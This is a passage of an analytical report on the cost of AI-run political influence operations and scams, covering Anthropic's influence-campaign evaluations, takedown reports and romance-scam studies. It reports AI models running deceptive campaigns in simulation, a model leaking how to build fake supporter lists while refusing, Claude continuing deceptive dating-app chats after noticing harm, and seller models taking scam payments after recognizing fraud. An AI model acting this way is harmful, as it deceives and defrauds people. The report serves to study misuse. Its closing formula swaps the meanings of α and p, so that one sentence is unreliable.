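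In July Anthropic still expected Opus 5 to need substantial human direction, but for "many" steps instead of "most". For Mythos 5.1 it listed no specific steps that required people. It concluded that the helpful-only version could run influence campaigns, but that nobody had established how well those campaigns would work on real people.

Anthropic assesses such results against two thresholds. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally require several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, a model must be able to run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, choosing its targets systematically. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

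Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because scores so close to the maximum can no longer distinguish models near the threshold, and because the simulated users were versions of Claude. Their responses can't show whether a person would come to trust the model or keep a new belief after the conversation.

Both reasons are sound, but the result still isn't reassuring, because a test that has become too easy can't measure the limit of a model's ability. The true level may just as easily be above the threshold as below it. Anthropic is developing a more realistic test. Meanwhile, it has released Mythos 5.2. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the model's November card also has a section on influence campaigns.

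### Ability and willingness

By contrast, the fully trained models, which are the ones customers can use, refused. In April, the fully trained version of Mythos Preview completed close to 0% of the tasks because it generally refused from the start. The fully trained models in the July and September cards also refused. An operator with an ordinary Claude subscription therefore couldn't have obtained the 29.5-point campaign by asking for it in those terms.

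Refusal is less reliable when the purpose emerges gradually. A separate Anthropic test uses 12 election scenarios, such as targeting voters by psychological profile or packaging invented election claims to go viral. Anthropic runs each scenario ten times, with a simulated user who escalates the request over several messages. Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately in 90% (±5 points) of these conversations without the extra instructions Anthropic adds on its own website. In one case it repeatedly refused to create a list of fake supporters but in the process described how someone could put one together.

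A 10% failure rate on isolated requests doesn't mean an operator can leave the model to run campaigns unattended. Someone would have to deal with each refusal, so automation would save less labour. Anthropic also monitors its customers and can close their accounts.

Neither obstacle applies to an operator using an open-weight model with little refusal training. Anthropic's cards give influence-campaign scores only for Claude models, so they don't show how well such an operator would do. Open models have generally trailed the best closed ones, and the gap between July's and September's scores suggests that even a lag of some months could matter. The refusals of today's best models may therefore delay cheap automation for determined operators more than they prevent it.

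### How much labour a simulation can show a model saves

Anthropic's thresholds allow a rough calculation. Assume that a model saves the same share of staff cost as the share of work it automates, and that everything else in the invented campaign stays the same:

| Share of staff work automated | Staff cost per person | Total per person | Cost per changed mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.40 | $4.00 | $200 |
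| Half (roughly Tier 1) | $0.70 | $3.30 | $165 |
| Nine-tenths (roughly Tier 2) | $0.14 | $2.74 | $137 |

Reaching Tier 2 would thus reduce the cost of a changed mind by about a third.

A test score can't simply replace the percentages in that table. Mythos 5.1 earned 92% of the available points for voter suppression, but points don't measure hours. The missing 8% could be a few minutes of work or a mistake so serious that someone has to watch the whole campaign to catch it. Anthropic reports no scores for human teams on the same tasks and no estimate of how long people would need for them, so we can't tell how many people the model replaces.

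The reported score is also a median, so in half of the eight attempts the model did no better than that. A commercial advertiser could accept an occasional bad week, but a covert operator risks exposure, and one clumsy persona might lead investigators to the others. Cautious operators may therefore keep paying for supervision even after the model can usually manage without it.

Automation also costs money to run, because an agent uses tokens to read posts, check results and plan its next steps, even when nobody is talking to it. At $8 per million input tokens, the list price of the leading closed models in late 2026, reading 1.25 million uncached tokens costs as much as an hour of work at $10. Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens its simulated campaigns used. A cheap model that could do the job would make this expense negligible.

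The simulation also doesn't help estimate how many people an account can engage before the platform removes it, which is the main unknown in the account formula. Anthropic based the simulated bans and rate limits on real platforms, but it had to choose how strict to make them. Real platforms can change their methods in response to a campaign, and real users can report an account that bothers them. A simulated user may also reply more readily than a person scrolling past a stranger's comment. A model that runs a simulated campaign perfectly might still lose its real accounts within a day or get no replies.

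The tests are more informative about whether a model can sustain a complicated project. Mythos 5.1 had to acquire accounts, run many personas across several platforms, recover from bans and sometimes switch to a new objective. In April, the abilities Anthropic found lacking included managing personas and coordinating their posts. By September a model could do most of this in simulation, so an operator with a comparable model that didn't refuse the work could probably manage with a much smaller staff than the Internet Research Agency's.

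## What known political operations did and reached, from takedown reports

Between 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published reports on influence operations they had caught misusing their models. The AI-generated text in these cases seldom reached many readers. The operations that did reach a large audience mostly did so through state broadcasters, popular accounts or established news sites. A few individuals did work that once took an office full of staff, but Chinese law enforcement still employed hundreds of people for its operations. Hardly any operations used AI to hold conversations with voters.

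### How companies find and rate operations

A takedown report is a company's account of an operation it found and removed. Social media platforms usually notice an operation once its posts are circulating, but an AI company may notice it earlier, because operators ask the model to plan campaigns, choose targets and draft material. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found most of them itself, but researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group pointed it to one in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI about Kenya led it to another.

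Investigators ban the accounts and search the internet for posts that match the model's output. A match shows where the text appeared and, if the platform displays view counts, how many views it got. Anthropic can't follow content after it leaves Claude, so its findings on reach depend on public posts, other companies and outside researchers.

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, later an investigator at OpenAI, devised in 2020. It has six categories:

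- **One:** the content stays in one community on one platform.
- **Two:** it appears on several platforms without catching on, or catches on in other communities on a single platform.
- **Three:** it appears on several platforms and real communities pick it up.
- **Four:** mainstream media carry it.
- **Five:** celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
- **Six:** it leads to a policy response or a call for violence.

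The scale measures how far content travels, not how many people see it or change their minds. OpenAI put a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader at the low end of Category Four because Argentine news sites had published some of its articles, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) put a Russian operation called Stop News only in Category Two, although one of its videos had 63,300 views. A cost estimate therefore can't use a category in place of a count of people reached.

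Ratings also change with the evidence. OpenAI had put Stop News in Category Three a year earlier, partly because the operation seemed to have partnerships with British websites. OpenAI lowered the rating after the French agency VIGINUM and other researchers found that the partnerships were probably fictional. Companies may also apply the definitions loosely. Anthropic put a Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence of a wider audience, so Category Two seems to fit better.

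### Eleven operations compared

OpenAI exposed the first six operations in the table, between February and October 2026. Anthropic exposed the other five, one in 2025 and four in September 2026. The companies rarely learn what an operation costs, so the budget column mostly shows who paid.

| Operation | Staff | Accounts | Budget | Use of AI | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | 300 in one province, more elsewhere | Thousands | State, amount unknown | Monitoring, profiling, translation, posts | Under 150 of one unit's 50,000 posts passed 300 shares or comments |
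| Rybar-linked network (Russia) | Unknown | At least ten on X and Telegram | Proposal of up to $600,000 a year | Posts, comments, translation | 57 to over 150,000 views per post in one batch; top of Category Three |
| Data-centre campaign (China) | Team at a private company | Unknown number on X | Provincial government clients, amount unknown | Comments, images, code, work reports | No meaningful breakout |
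| Burke Institute (Russia) | At least two operators | About a dozen Telegram channels, plus others | Unknown | Promotional posts, replies | 10,000–20,000 followers per Telegram channel; low Category Three |
| Fake research centre (Russia) | Operators in Russia, researchers in Latin America | Unknown | Unknown | Mostly internal reports, some forgeries | Fact-checks and official denials; Category Five |
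| Fake journalists (Iran) | Unknown | Seven invented journalists, plus commenting accounts | Unknown | Articles, pitches, comments | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| Influence-for-hire service | Unknown | Over 100 | Paying clients, amount unknown | Choosing when to like, share or comment; writing replies | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts; nothing viral |
| Fake news network (France) | An advertising agency | About 70 news sites and 320 X accounts | Probably paying clients, amount unknown | Writing and rewriting articles | Little engagement; Category Two |
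| Malaysian election platform | A technology company in Istanbul | About 1,000 | Sold as a service, price unknown | Software, voter targeting, fake news | No breakout; Category Two |
| Bangladeshi fake news | One person | Several channels on three platforms | Unknown | Headlines, stories, image prompts | No known wider audience; Category Three |
| UAE-directed network | One known Claude user | About 300 | Central funding, amount unknown | Briefings, profiles, testimony | Several platforms; Category Three |

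### One operator, several jobs

The clearest example of a one-person operation comes from Bangladesh. Its operator wanted to help the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024, and used a program to request 15 headlines, 3 invented news stories and 15 image prompts at a time from Claude. The results became videos aimed at rural supporters, and a second program scheduled uploads to YouTube. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, or about a hundred batches. If a person needed an hour to write each story, 300 would take seven or eight weeks of full-time work. Using Claude avoided that work, but the operator still had to find viewers.

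The UAE-directed network did a wider range of work. One person used Claude to help manage about 300 fake influencer accounts, draft testimony for the UN Human Rights Council and profile 18 members of the European Parliament. The same person created a front organization that copied the identity of a Swiss organization. A file of standing instructions kept this work consistent over hundreds of sessions, which would require a manager in a human team.

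But an operation with one Claude user may still have a large staff. The operator in this case also paid for the network that spread the content, and Anthropic doesn't know how many people worked there. Anthropic's overview says the testimony was delivered at the Council, but in its account of the case, Anthropic can't confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

In the Malaysian case, AI mainly saved the cost of programmers. The company behind the platform used Claude's coding tool to build software that managed the fake accounts and used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. A firm that sells influence can spread the fixed cost of software over many clients, and if AI lowers that cost, the firm can afford to take on smaller campaigns. It still has to prepare the accounts, and this platform kept each one active for a while before using it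 in a campaign.

The company's own reach figures are almost no use as evidence of persuasion. Its dashboard recorded millions of interactions for one senior official's account, which Anthropic couldn't verify, and someone requested a million artificial views for the prime minister. A million fake views would cost about €110 at the price mentioned earlier, €10 for 90,000, and no voter would have to see anything.

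### Hundreds of staff in China

OpenAI learned of China's "cyber special operations" from a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who wanted help polishing status reports. According to one report, the user's province had 300 operators. Others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams also used AI to write posts, translate, and monitor and profile people. The user said the teams in the province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

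Much of the work these people did was not writing. The user described more than 100 tactics, such as filing thousands of false complaints against a dissident's account, forging documents from an American court, and putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. Operators also had to cope with losing accounts. Platforms removed almost 200 of them within days in a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. So the size of this workforce is a poor guide to how many people a campaign needs for persuasion alone.

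One unit published over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. Some of those reactions may have come from the operation's own accounts.

A rough calculation shows that cheaper writing would help little. At Musser's estimate of $0.44 per human-written post, 50,000 posts would cost $22,000, or about $147 for each one that passed 300 shares or comments. At the top of Musser's range for machine-written text, the same posts would cost $1,200, or $8 for each one that passed 300. The saving of about $21,000 is less than 1% of the yearly wages of 300 people, which would be $3 million if each earned $10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration.

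### Reach depends on the channel

The fake news network run by a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. If each article took 1,500 tokens to write, generating them all would cost about $7 with GPT-6 Luna or $535 with GPT-6.2 Astra at late-2026 prices. Most of the articles drew little visible response from real readers.

OpenAI found something close to a natural experiment in a network linked to Rybar, a Russian media brand whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A ChatGPT user connected to Rybar generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular post had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. The most popular post thus had about 2,600 times as many views as the least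 popular, although both cost the same to write.

OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably determined how many views the posts got. Six posts are a small sample, and their wording differed, but wording seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. An operator without popular accounts has to build, buy or hire them, and that cost can't be estimated from the price of AI text.

The same user asked ChatGPT to translate and edit proposals for interference in African politics. The proposals included local agents and large events as well as online work, and the most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. That is about what Project Lakhta budgeted for two weeks in September 2016. At the invented campaign's $4.00 per person, $600,000 would pay for 150,000 conversations and change about 3,000 minds. OpenAI found no sign that anyone carried out the proposals.

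Operators can also reach people through news outlets that already have an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in news outlets. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few views or replies. They had the same AI tools for both tasks, so the articles' larger potential audience came mainly from the outlets.

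NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, among the campaigns OpenAI checked, those that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. Anthropic likewise found the widest real audiences where state media distributed the content. In the Central African Republic, for example, a radio station broadcast a Russian operation's material every day.

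The Russian operation in OpenAI's October report ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Antoniuk, the centre's local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and much of what it published was their own research. Some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed the operation in Category Five, higher than any other it had disrupted before.

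This operation used AI mostly for internal reports, but also for forged documents and audio scripts. Its success is therefore weak evidence that AI made influence cheaper. OpenAI thought both October cases closely resembled complex operations from before generative AI.

None of the five cases in OpenAI's first report on influence operations, published in May 2024, scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI has since examined many more operations, which makes it more likely to find an unusually successful one, so the higher ratings since then don't necessarily mean that operations have become more effective.

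A respectable front doesn't guarantee an audience either. The International Burke Institute, which OpenAI exposed in August 2026, presented itself as a community of experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, which is even cheaper than generating text. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to promote the site, and most of those posts had few views.

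The institute issued a statement disputing press coverage of OpenAI's findings. But CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* points out that the statement didn't address UNICEF's denial of the partnership the institute advertises.

The Chinese campaign against data centres tried to exploit an existing grievance. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts posing as Americans on X and complaining that AI was raising household electricity bills, often with links to genuine news stories. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout to a wider audience. A planning document from the same team recommended combining ordinary Facebook posts with paid advertisements, so the operators apparently expected to pay for attention.

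### Why so few operations hold conversations

The influence-for-hire service from 2025 came closest to a conversational campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes how Claude decided whether each of over 100 personas should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts and promoted moderate political views over a long period instead of trying to go viral. But a like counts as engagement, and Anthropic doesn't report how many people replied.

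The case gives a rough idea of how many people an account can reach. If 100 personas engaged with 20,000 people, each persona engaged with 200 on average. If one in 50 of those people replied, as assumed earlier for illustration, each persona would have started four conversations. An X account that cost $5.10 to verify and prepare would then add about $1.28 to the cost of each conversation.

Others may stick to publishing partly because their managers and clients reward volume. In the campaign for the alleged cult leader, instructions to a contractor in Pakistan called for 20 posts a day from every fake account and daily progress updates. The Malaysian platform counted likes and views. Operators can easily report the number of posts, but they can't see whether a stranger's opinion has changed.

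Cost may be another reason, since the recruitment trials suggest that people willing to talk are expensive to find. Scammers can recover that cost from their victims, and OpenAI's February report describes a romance scam partly run by a chatbot. This explanation fits the evidence, but no report describes a political operator who tried conversations and gave up because of cost.

Weak technology is a less convincing explanation. The operations Anthropic caught used older or smaller models than Fable and Mythos, but chatbots were already changing people's opinions in experiments in 2024. In one of the September cases, an Iranian opposition network used Claude to impersonate an activist in live conversations. Operators may have just added AI to the way they already worked. Anthropic found several who used Claude as an extra writer or editor in an existing newsroom.

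Some operators also had little reason to persuade anyone, since they could harass a dissident, discredit a UN official or inflate a politician's view count without holding conversations with voters.

The explanation about rewards has the most direct support. It also fits the American midterms, where campaigns that needed votes experimented with AI texting. If this explanation is correct, covert operators could change their methods quickly once a client started paying for measured changes in opinion instead of posts. Such a client would have to survey the target population, which is expensive.

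Investigators may also be missing conversations, because they can search for public posts that match a model's output but not for private messages. An AI company can still see the messages that operators enter into its own model, which is how OpenAI learned what some scammers were writing to victims. Political conversations are therefore probably rare among the ChatGPT and Claude cases that the companies know about. The reports contain much less information about operators who use other models.

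### What the companies can't see

The campaign against Takaichi shows how easily an operation can escape an AI company's notice. In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan it, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The posts OpenAI then found online didn't appear to come from its models. If the user had also written the reports with a local model, OpenAI might never have learned of the campaign. Open-weight models are therefore missing from most of this evidence, even though a careful operator has good reason to use them.

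Governments and platforms find operations that AI companies might miss. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) announced a search of 968 accounts that Russian operators had used in an AI-enhanced bot farm. In August 2026, X reported finding about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Only about 200 of them posted anti-AI content, so an investigation that began with those posts could easily miss the other 99.9%. It is unclear from X's total how many of the accounts used AI.

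The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its selection as the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. Inventive uses of AI are therefore probably overrepresented, and nobody can estimate from these cases what share of operations one person could run. OpenAI had an interest in the data-centre report, since it depends on data centres and a second campaign in the report attacked the company. That interest may have affected which operations it described in detail, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

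Takedowns can make operations look less effective than they would have become. Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience, and a few weeks of activity isn't enough to estimate how many people a campaign would have reached in a year. But early takedowns don't fully explain the low reach, because the Chinese operations had run for years and most of the posts OpenAI found still attracted almost nobody.

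Much of the evidence about staff and results comes from the operators themselves, who may exaggerate to impress a superior or a client. The figure of 300 Chinese staff comes from one user's reports, and OpenAI couldn't verify all of that user's claims. The count of 150 successful posts out of 50,000 is easier to believe because it makes the unit look bad.

NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* contrasts the labour-intensive operations of 2016–2020 with newer ones it describes as highly automated and indistinguishable from real people. The Bangladeshi operation supports part of this description, since it needed little supervision once running. Other cases look far less advanced. For example, a Chinese network that OpenAI described in 2025 used stock photos and default account names, and Philippine journalists discovered part of it independently. But investigators can describe only the accounts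 they recognize as fake, so their reports are bound to overrepresent clumsy operations.

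## Long one-to-one deceptions, from cases of fraud, recruitment and impersonation

Scammers routinely hold long one-to-one conversations, which covert political operations seldom attempt. They buy advertisements, run chatbots, and pay or coerce staff to message one person for days or weeks. In the few known political cases, the operators targeted people of particular value to them, such as possible informants, rather than ordinary voters.

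### What AI did in a romance scam

The scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait" very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men. It advertised a high-end dating and escort service on social media to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning the ChatGPT accounts involved, along with a customer that had connected the scam's own software to OpenAI's models.

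| Stage | Work done by AI | Work done by people |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Wrote promotional texts | Chose the audience and paid for the ads |
| First contact | A chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent people on to Telegram | Apparently none |
| Building trust | Sent some messages automatically and drafted others | Staff ran part of the conversation |
| Taking money | Drafted and translated messages | A "mentor" pressed victims to pay for invented tasks, then staff made a last, larger demand |
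| Management | Wrote daily reports and translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers | Supervisors ran the departments and estimated how much to take from each victim |

AI worked alone only at first contact, the stage when scammers deal with the most people who will never pay. Staff joined in as targets became more likely to pay.

The scammers' own messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah from a victim, about $1,200, although OpenAI's report gives the amount as $12,000. OpenAI thinks the targeted ads were a key reason people engaged, so this scam paid to recruit its targets, much as a campaign with an open chatbot would.

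### A week of messages with an AI

People also handle the last stage in larger scam organizations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact and built trust, almost entirely through text. Senior staff then took over and extracted the money. That last stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work, so a scam has little to gain by automating it. Senior staff presumably cost more than coerced workers, so automating the text work would save less than 87% of staff costs.

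The researchers also tested whether AI could do the trust-building. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI system built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

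The difference in compliance therefore amounts to about six people. The AI also recommended a productivity app, which may have been easier to accept than the puzzle game the human partners recommended. The human partners had six hours of training, far less practice than a real scammer has. Above all, installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

The study gives better evidence that an AI can pass as a person for a week. Some volunteers had doubts, but nearly all of them decided that their partner was human. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which. A covert political persona could probably go undetected for as long, but strangers might not keep talking to it. The volunteers had agreed to daily conversations, and 10 of the 32 who enrolled still dropped out.

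### Dating apps that charge for messages

A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and used AI personas for about three-quarters of the profiles. It earned money from the conversations themselves by charging users for messages beyond a limit. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people.

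That is at most 94 messages per person on average, close to the hundred exchanges that would cost between 3 and 31 cents with the cheap models of late 2026. An average of 31 cents from each user would then cover the inference. The studio used Claude, and Anthropic doesn't report what the studio spent or earned. The studio also paid real people for each message, video call and social media follow, because the AI couldn't appear on live video and users might have become suspicious without it.

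Claude almost never broke character, because its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app and nothing in the conversations showed how the studio made money. In a few cases, including some where users disclosed serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. A political persona that spent its first weeks on small talk would look just as harmless to the model writing its messages.

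### AI against trafficked labour

Insiders interviewed in late 2024 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to AI models. Each target may receive little of that labour. In *Four days to make victims fall in love*, Kinetz (2026) describes a man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar who typically chatted with more than 100 people at once, using software built with American AI models. He had orders to make each victim fall in love within four days, and he targeted some 50,000 people in a month.

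Even if he worked 16 hours every day, he had only about 35 seconds per person. Most of the 50,000 can't have received more than a few messages. If holding such a worker cost $1,000 a month (an illustrative figure), labour would cost two cents per target. An AI model would have to be very cheap to beat that, although a target who stayed for weeks would take far more of the worker's time.

By December 2026 the comparison seemed to have reversed. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) tested AI agents in a simulated online environment and estimated that medium-sized open-weight models could cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90% compared with human labour. The safety features of frontier models held up, and very small models weren't capable enough to run the scam on their own.

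Their simulation also suggests that full automation is unreliable. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), only 11% of runs reached the point of emailing a request for a bank transfer, all of them with open models. This average includes models that refused and models that were too weak, so a scammer who chose the best open model would do better. However, the agent only had to send the request, and no real person had to believe it.

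Frontier models refuse scams less reliably when the scam looks like ordinary business. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) told ten models to play a seller who gives away patio furniture and collects a $70 delivery fee in advance. The instructions didn't say this was a scam. Eight models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, played along in nearly every conversation, while Grok 4.7 always refused. Of 1,200 conversations, 737 ended in payment, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per payment.

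The buyers were also AI models, instructed to want the furniture, so the 61% success rate can't predict how many people would pay. Buyers who wanted proof of the seller's identity paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. The result is more useful as a measure of how willing the seller models were to take part in a scam. In 133 of the conversations that ended in payment, the seller had recognized a possible scam and still took the money.

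Scammers and governments can also switch to other AI models. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that some actors had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble.

### Impersonating an activist

Anthropic linked the Iranian opposition network that impersonated an activist to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK). The operators had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts and copy his style. The AI then discussed politics with his contacts through a clone of his personal account, and they apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI.

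The contacts already knew the activist and had reason to answer him, so the operation avoided most of the recruitment cost that makes political conversation expensive and needed no time to build trust. But this approach is hard to expand because each new audience requires impersonating another person its members trust. The real activist can also end the deception by warning his friends.

Persuasion was only part of the purpose. The operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also used the impersonation accounts to send a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone changed their mind.

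Even with AI, this was not a small operation. At least four of the people involved worked for the official media of the MEK's political wing, and a committee approved content. An operator who impersonates someone to that person's friends has good reason to pay for supervision, because one wrong detail could expose the whole account.

### Recruiting sources without their language

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes an attempt to recruit informants in Syria. The operator, whom Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government, wanted people with access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army and offered to pay for information. The operator worked in Chinese and spoke no Arabic. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived, and played the part of an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the approach was convincing.

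Here AI replaced a translator and a regional specialist, while a person still directed the conversations over several days. The operator also used Claude to search chat messages collected in bulk for people who might be vulnerable because of money problems, separation from their families or disillusionment. Claude refused several of the most serious requests, including covert interrogation and creating fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic describes recruitment attempts but doesn't report that anyone agreed.

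Klein thinks AI makes the kind of surveillance work described in the report cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The Syrian case is consistent with this, since Chinese state security was already interested in Uyghurs abroad. AI made it possible for someone who didn't know the language to approach them.

### When a conversation pays for itself

Squire notes that a scam is profitable only if tokens are very cheap, most conversations are with people who will pay, or each payment is large enough to cover the failures. A scammer breaks even when

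> conversion rate × money taken per victim = cost per target

A scammer's profit is the money left after expenses such as laundering, minus the amount spent on everyone they contacted.

The table shows how many targets the money lost by one victim would cover. The first column of results assumes $4.00 per target, as in the invented political campaign, and the second assumes $40.00, to allow for a longer relationship. The largest loss, £9,051 or roughly $12,000, is the average among romance-scam victims aged 75 to 84 who reported to Lloyds Banking Group in the year to August 2026 (SmarterArticles, *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z*, 2026).

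| Money taken from one victim | Break-even at $4 per target | Break-even at $40 per target |
|---|---|---|
| $70 (Squire's delivery fee) | 1 victim in about 18 targets | 1 in about 2 |
| $1,200 (one demand in Date Bait) | 1 in 300 | 1 in 30 |
| $12,000 (average loss at ages 75 to 84) | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300 |

A scammer who takes $12,000 from each victim can spend $40 on each target and still profit if 99.6% of targets never pay. Scammers can therefore also afford better accounts. Insiders in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* said that profiles often used identities that cost $70 to $100. The invented campaign's budget for accounts is $0.50 per person, so each such identity would have to engage 140 to 200 people.

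In politics, the equivalent of the money taken is what a sponsor would pay for one more supporter:

> lasting effect × value of one changed mind = cost per person reached

In the hypothetical campaign, changing one person's mind cost $200, so the result had to be worth at least that much to the sponsor. The sponsor has to provide the whole budget in advance, while a scammer can use the first victims' money to find the next ones.

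At $40 per person and a lasting effect of 2 percentage points, each changed mind would cost $2,000. To keep the cost at $200, the longer relationship would have to raise the lasting effect to 20 points. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the lasting effect was only 5 to 7 points, even among paid participants.

Scammers also learn within days which conversations led to payment, and can drop the rest. Scam compounds give up early on people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, and the Date Bait scammers estimated in advance how much they could take from each target. A political operator can't see which conversations led to votes, because the ballot is secret.

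Political campaigns could still use tools whose development was paid for by fraud or commerce. Anthropic mentions a 2025 case in which someone offered other scammers a bot that wrote dating messages. In Kenya, one person used a single AI process to produce both fake grassroots posts about politics and promotions for retail brands. An operator who can rent software for running personas saves on development but still has to pay to find each person to talk to.

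### A few victims or thousands of voters

Suppose a scam contacts 10,000 people at $4.00 each and defrauds ten of them, or 0.1%, of $12,000 each. It spends $40,000 and takes $120,000, which makes it a good business. A political campaign that spent the same and changed ten minds would pay $4,000 for each, and it would almost always fail because ten votes rarely decide an election.

Success in fraud is weak evidence of how persuasive AI would be with the average voter. Scams depend on the most susceptible targets, many of whom came looking for romance and so have a reason to keep talking. An AI could become much better at deceiving the most vulnerable person in a thousand without noticeably changing the average effect that the political experiments measure.

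Partial success can also be worth less in an election than in fraud. A scammer who hoped for ten victims and finds nine keeps the money from all nine, but a campaign that needs 10,000 extra votes and gains 9,000 still loses. Its sponsor may get nothing unless a narrower defeat is worth something. Because nobody knows the margin in advance, a cautious sponsor would have to pay to win more votes than it expects to need.

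A campaign can justify spending more on each person when its political goal depends on only a few people. If an informant is worth $50,000 to an intelligence service and one approach in a hundred succeeds, the service can spend up to $500 on each target without losing money, 125 times the invented campaign's cost per voter. That would easily cover a frontier model, a human supervisor and months of conversation. Influencing a journalist, a party official or a legislator with a deciding vote could justify similar spending.

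## A model of the cost curve to 2030

The cost of a conversation with an openly advertised chatbot will probably change little between 2026 and 2030, because nearly all of the money is spent on finding people to talk to. Covert replies could become about 60% cheaper and long relationships about 50% cheaper, mainly because fewer people would be needed to check what the AI writes. These estimates extend an earlier model of the cost of writing propaganda posts.

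### Musser's model of written propaganda

Musser started with the cost of one post written by a person. If a writer earns *w* dollars an hour and produces *L* posts an hour, each post costs *w*/*L* dollars. Press reports on Russian operations suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. The average cost over 10,000 random draws from those ranges was $0.44 per post, the figure mentioned earlier.

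In the alternative, a language model drafts posts and a person checks them. Checking is *α* times as fast as writing, generating a draft costs *IC*, and a share *p* of the drafts is good enough to use:

> cost per usable post = (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) / *p*

Dividing by *p* accounts for rejected drafts, which the operator also pays for. Musser let *α* vary from 2 to 10, based mostly on studies of programmers working with AI. On average, checking a draft costs about 9 cents and generating it about 1 cent. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, a post costs about 13 cents, a saving of roughly 70%. Over ten million posts, the operator saves about $3 million (95% interval $430,000 to $9.4 million).

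AI doesn't have to be very reliable to save money, because generating a draft is so cheap. It saves money roughly whenever *α*, the share of its drafts that are usable, is greater than 1/*p*, where *p* is how many times faster a person checks a draft than writes one. Someone who checks five times as fast as they write needs only one usable draft in five. Averaged over all the draws, AI became worthwhile once 25% of its drafts were usable (interval 12% to 51%).

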